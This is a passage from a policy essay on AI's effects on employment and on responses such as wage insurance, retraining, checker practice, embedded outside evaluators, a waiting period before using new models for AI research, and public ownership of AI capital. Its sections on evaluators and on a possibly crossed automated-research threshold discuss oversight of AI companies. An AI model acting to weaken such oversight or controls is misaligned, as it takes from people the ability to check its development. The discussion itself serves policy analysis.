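Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same trouble in unemployment figures and found no spike among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who would have become a junior programmer may be working in a shop instead, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment.

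So AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026, but it may have begun to close off some careers to beginners. These figures are a poor guide to the next five years, because AI's abilities have been changing much faster than employment.

### Measuring AI use by task

To help the right people, a government needs to know which tasks machines are taking over. The main US figure on business use of AI provides little information about this. It is the share of establishments that use AI, which was 25.0% in late 2026, according to Lichtenberg's article on the layoff count. A bakery whose owner drafts emails with AI counts the same as an insurer whose AI settles claims. The Census Bureau also broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier answers aren't directly comparable.

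A better survey would ask, for each main task in a job, how many hours people spent on it, whether AI did it or helped with it, and how long someone spent checking the result. The answers would let economists distinguish an accountant whose AI prepares a first draft from one whose AI has taken over the ledger. The contrast between jobs where AI replaces tasks and jobs where it helps with them suggests that this distinction matters for employment.

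Some of the data already exist. Stanford and the payroll company ADP are building a live dashboard on AI and entry-level work, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'*. AI companies have records of what customers ask for, but each has only its own customers' requests, and a request for a contract doesn't show whether a lawyer then rewrote it. Payroll data show who lost hours but not which task they lost. Linking the two kinds of data would help a lot, though it would require strong protection for workers' privacy.

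### Wage insurance

Ordinary unemployment insurance pays people while they have no job, whereas wage insurance temporarily covers part of the difference when they take a new job at lower pay.

The United States has tried this within Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid less than $50,000 could receive half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. A clerk whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would get $8,000 in the first year and the remaining $2,000 in the second.

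*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compared workers on either side of the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The programme roughly paid for itself, because people who are working pay taxes and don't draw unemployment benefits. A Canadian randomised trial in the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project, offered displaced workers three quarters of their lost earnings and had a much smaller effect on how many returned to work. The evidence for wage insurance is therefore promising, but it comes from a few programmes that were small compared with the labour market.

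Speed matters for people displaced by AI, who seem to search longer for work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that they take about five weeks longer to find a new job, and that workers aged 35 and over are affected most. Wage insurance suits these older workers well, but it does nothing for a 22-year-old who never got a first job, because there is no previous wage to insure.

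### Retraining

TAA also paid for workers' training, often for a year or more, and extended their unemployment benefits while they trained. The evidence on whether this worked is mixed.

A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica found that four years after losing their jobs, participants still earned less than similar workers outside the programme. Participants had spent much of that time in class, and the comparison workers may also have been easier to employ from the start. Hyman avoided the second problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) by comparing workers whose cases happened to go to lenient government investigators, who were more likely to let a group into the programme, with workers whose cases went to stricter ones. Workers who got in because their investigator was lenient earned about $50,000 more over ten years than those who did not get in, but the yearly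 gain had faded to nothing by the end of the decade.

Training for jobs in one industry has done better. These sector-based programmes screen applicants, teach a skill that local employers want, help with problems such as childcare and transport, and introduce trainees to employers. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised evaluations in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). Soon after training, participants earned roughly 10% to 40% more than people who applied but lost the lottery for a place. Most of the gain came from better-paid jobs rather than a higher chance of having a job.

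Two features of these programmes limit how widely their results apply. They turn away applicants who lack basic skills or motivation, so a scheme open to everyone would probably do worse. They also depend on knowing which jobs will last. Per Scholas, a New York programme with some of the largest gains, trained people for computer support, which AI now does well. Unlike a two-year degree, a four-month programme can change its courses quickly and pay for itself even if the new job lasts only a few years.

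### Entry-level work as a route to expertise

Beginners in many professions do simple tasks for low pay while learning harder ones. If AI takes over the simple tasks, firms lose their reason to hire beginners, although they will still need experts in ten years. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes searching, drafting and making spreadsheets as the work through which newcomers acquire judgement. Companies notice that AI can do these tasks but overlook that people need the practice.

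Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $60,000 a year, and the trainee produces $55,000 worth of routine work. (The numbers are invented.) Training then costs the firm $5,000 a year, which it can earn back if the trainee stays. If AI can do the same work for $5,000, the trainee's work is worth only that much, and training costs the firm $55,000 a year. A trainee who leaves for a rival after three years takes $165,000 of training with them. Each firm therefore does better by hiring people whom other firms have trained, but if every firm does this, no one gets trained.

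A subsidy could cover part of the cost. US hospitals already receive public money for training new doctors, since the whole country benefits from them. But subsidies can miss beginners. In 2017 the United Kingdom began charging large employers a levy that they could get back by training apprentices. The number of new apprentices fell by about a quarter in the first full year, and employers shifted towards training older staff they already employed. A subsidy limited to people under 25, or to people in their first job in a field, would be harder to divert to experienced staff.

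Firms could also change what beginners do. A trainee can work through a case unaided, compare the result with the AI's, and explain every difference to a senior colleague. This costs more than letting the AI do the case alone, and nobody has yet shown that it produces experts as good as those trained the old way. Preserving trainee jobs with subsidies also risks paying for several years of preparation for a career that no longer exists, if machines can do the senior work by the time the trainee is ready for it.

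### Keeping checkers in practice

People who supervise reliable machines can lose the skills they need when the machines fail. Airlines deal with this by having pilots practise emergencies in simulators. Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are good. A hospital could likewise have doctors do a fixed share of examinations without AI.

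Attention is a separate problem from skill. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in pictures. The volunteers missed the object 7% of the time when half of the pictures contained it, but 30% of the time when only 1% did. A person checking a very accurate AI is also looking for errors that rarely appear.

Airports partly remedy this with software that occasionally inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into an X-ray of someone's bag, then tells the screener it was a test. This makes threats less rare and lets the airport continuously measure how many each screener catches. An insurer could likewise plant wrong decisions among the claims its AI has settled. If one claim in fifty were planted, checking would take about 2% longer.

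However, people can only plant mistakes they have thought of, so a checker who catches every planted error may still miss a new kind of error from the AI. Practice also costs money when nothing is going wrong, so firms will tend to cut it unless a regulator or an insurer requires them to report the catch rate.

### Public reporting and outside evaluators

The measures so far would not affect the automation of AI research. Few people outside the companies can see how far it has gone, except through summaries such as the success rates OpenAI publishes for its own agents.

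A reporting rule could require every large AI company to publish the same few figures each quarter, such as the share of research tasks that agents finish unaided, the computing power those agents use, and how fast its models are improving. These measures would need frequent replacement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

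Companies also have good commercial reasons to keep this information secret. One answer is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff such access, and compared them to resident bank examiners.

METR's earlier eleven-week study at Anthropic shows what this can achieve. METR could publish its main conclusions and had the right to say whether they depended on anything Anthropic had removed. An ordinary company report would give readers no such warning. But the comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a government that can close the bank, while METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there at all.

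In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes legally requiring all the leading companies to have embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing. This would remove the most obvious weakness of voluntary evaluation, which is that a company can end an evaluation it finds inconvenient.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's most distinctive proposal is a speed limit. A company that trains a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait before using it to improve future models. He suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially.

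During the wait, the company continues its research with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 30% faster. The company would then get as much done in 60 days with the old model as in 46 days with the new one, a loss of about two weeks. If the new model would double the pace, the loss would be 30 days. The wait slows research most when models are improving fastest. It also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it helps develop its successor.

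Forecasters have estimated the total delay using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a research group. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays for the automation of AI research and of nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives median delays for superintelligence.

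| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

These numbers all come from versions of one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland stresses how uncertain they are. His figures for the longer wait are also generous, because they assume it applies to every small improvement. If it applied only to upgrades "significantly" better than the last version, a company could avoid it by making a series of modest ones.

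Even so, the estimates fall well short of Amodei's aim. He argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks. Lifland likes the idea of a waiting period but wants a longer one, and prefers limits on the computing power companies may devote to AI research. He would rather pause that research now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China, but Amodei considers a pause infeasible and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

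Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to an 84-day delay only if all research stopped during each wait.

Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. But the postponement let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring. A pause that barely slows AI can still be worthwhile if people use it to finish protections they would otherwise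 have put off.

Others object to who is making the proposal. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked of the September essay whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This objection is a good reason to let a public agency set and enforce the wait, but a weaker reason to reject the wait, because it would set back the company with the best new model the most.

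### Policies that depend on a trigger

Nobody knows whether automation will be slow or fast, so a government can decide in advance what it will do in each case. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact* groups policy ideas by how disruptive AI turns out to be. It lists training grants, tax incentives for keeping and retraining workers, and faster permits for AI infrastructure as sensible in nearly all scenarios. For moderate disruption, it adds a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers displaced by AI, and possibly taxes on computing power or AI's output. For rapid disruption, it considers public investment funds with stakes in AI and new taxes that don't depend on wages. The paper offers these as ideas to study and does not endorse them all.

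A plan of this kind also needs a trigger, a measured threshold at which the next set of policies begins. The US Extended Benefits programme, for example, automatically lengthens unemployment payments when a state's unemployment rises far enough. An automatic trigger avoids months of argument, which matters if adoption comes in sudden jumps.

Unemployment would be a poor trigger for AI, since young people can lose their way into a profession without becoming unemployed. Wages could be worse, because they may keep rising until shortly before they collapse. The share of national income that goes to workers looks more useful. In the earlier example from Korinek and Suh's model, with ten times as much machine work as human work, their formulas give these results:

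| Share of tasks automated | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 80% | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% (peak wage) | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 1.6 | 14% |

By the time wages peak, workers' share of income has already fallen by 15 percentage points. The signal would be less clear in a real economy. The US share has fallen by several points since 2000 for reasons that economists still dispute, so a trigger set too low would produce false alarms. Statisticians also revise the figure for years afterwards. Combining the share with task-level data would reduce false alarms.

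AI companies have triggers too, and these can be hard to apply. Anthropic, for example, has set an early warning threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but says those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. If the people who must act on a trigger also decide whether it has been met, they can interpret it in a way that lets them wait.

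### What total automation would demand

Wage insurance, retraining and apprenticeships help people earn a living from work. If machines did every task better and more cheaply, most people would need an income from somewhere else.

The simplest form is a regular payment to everyone. In an American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Compared with a group that got $50 a month, recipients were about 2 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked a little over an hour less each week. This drop in work would hardly matter under total automation, but it is a drawback under partial automation because the economy still needs their work and the tax on it. The trial didn't test how to fund payments to everyone, which is the harder problem.

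If the public owned part of the machines, it would have an income that rises when wages fall, unlike the revenue from a wage tax. The comparison below uses Korinek and Suh's example, with total wages before automation set to 1. It shows what a 10% tax on wages would raise and what a public fund that owned a tenth of the machines would earn.

| Share of tasks automated | 10% tax on wages | Fund owning 10% of machines |
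|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| 85% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If we ignore the cost of replacing machines, the fund earns almost nothing until machines do most tasks, then earns enough to double what workers receive. It needs no trigger because its income depends directly on how much of the economy belongs to the owners of machines. But someone has to acquire that tenth through purchases or taxes, and shares in AI companies will probably cost far more once everyone expects full automation.

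Alaska has run something similar since 1982. A state fund invests oil revenue and pays every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016, during a budget deficit, the governor vetoed about half of that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. A dividend is an unreliable replacement for a wage if the government can cut it. Giving each person their own shares would make the income harder to take away, but people can sell shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to the people who ended up owning the companies. Banning the sale of shares would avoid this, and the shares could be passed on or cancelled at death.

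Ownership also depends on people keeping enough political power to defend it. Governments funded by oil need their citizens' taxes less, and Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. The order of events may matter for automation too, which is a reason to settle voting rights, control of public funds and limits on automated police and armies while governments still need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders.

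### Which measures serve both cases

| Measure | If automation stays partial | If automation becomes total |
|---|---|---|
| Task-level measurement | Directs help to the right workers | Gives warning, then loses most of its use |
| Wage insurance | Gets people back to work sooner | Wasted, with few jobs to go back to |
| Retraining | Pays if the new job lasts | Mostly wasted |
| Support for entry-level work | Maintains the supply of experts | Wasted, except for people who oversee AI |
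| Practice for checkers | Essential where mistakes are dangerous | Useful only if people still have the final say |
| Evaluators and waiting periods | Give some control over the pace | More valuable, because the danger is greater |
| Taxes that don't depend on wages | Useful protection | Essential |
| Public ownership of capital | An ordinary investment | Essential |

Wage insurance wastes little money if total automation arrives, because the government pays only when somebody takes a new job and can close the scheme at any time. Short courses are nearly as easy to stop. Long degrees and ten-year apprenticeships are riskier, and could waste years of people's time as well as public money.

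A public fund loses much less if the forecast is wrong. If automation stalls at half of all tasks, the country still owns the shares and any returns they earned, though it has given up whatever else the money could have bought, such as better schools. A missed chance to buy is harder to make up for, because a fund started after wages have collapsed would have to buy shares from owners who no longer need to sell.
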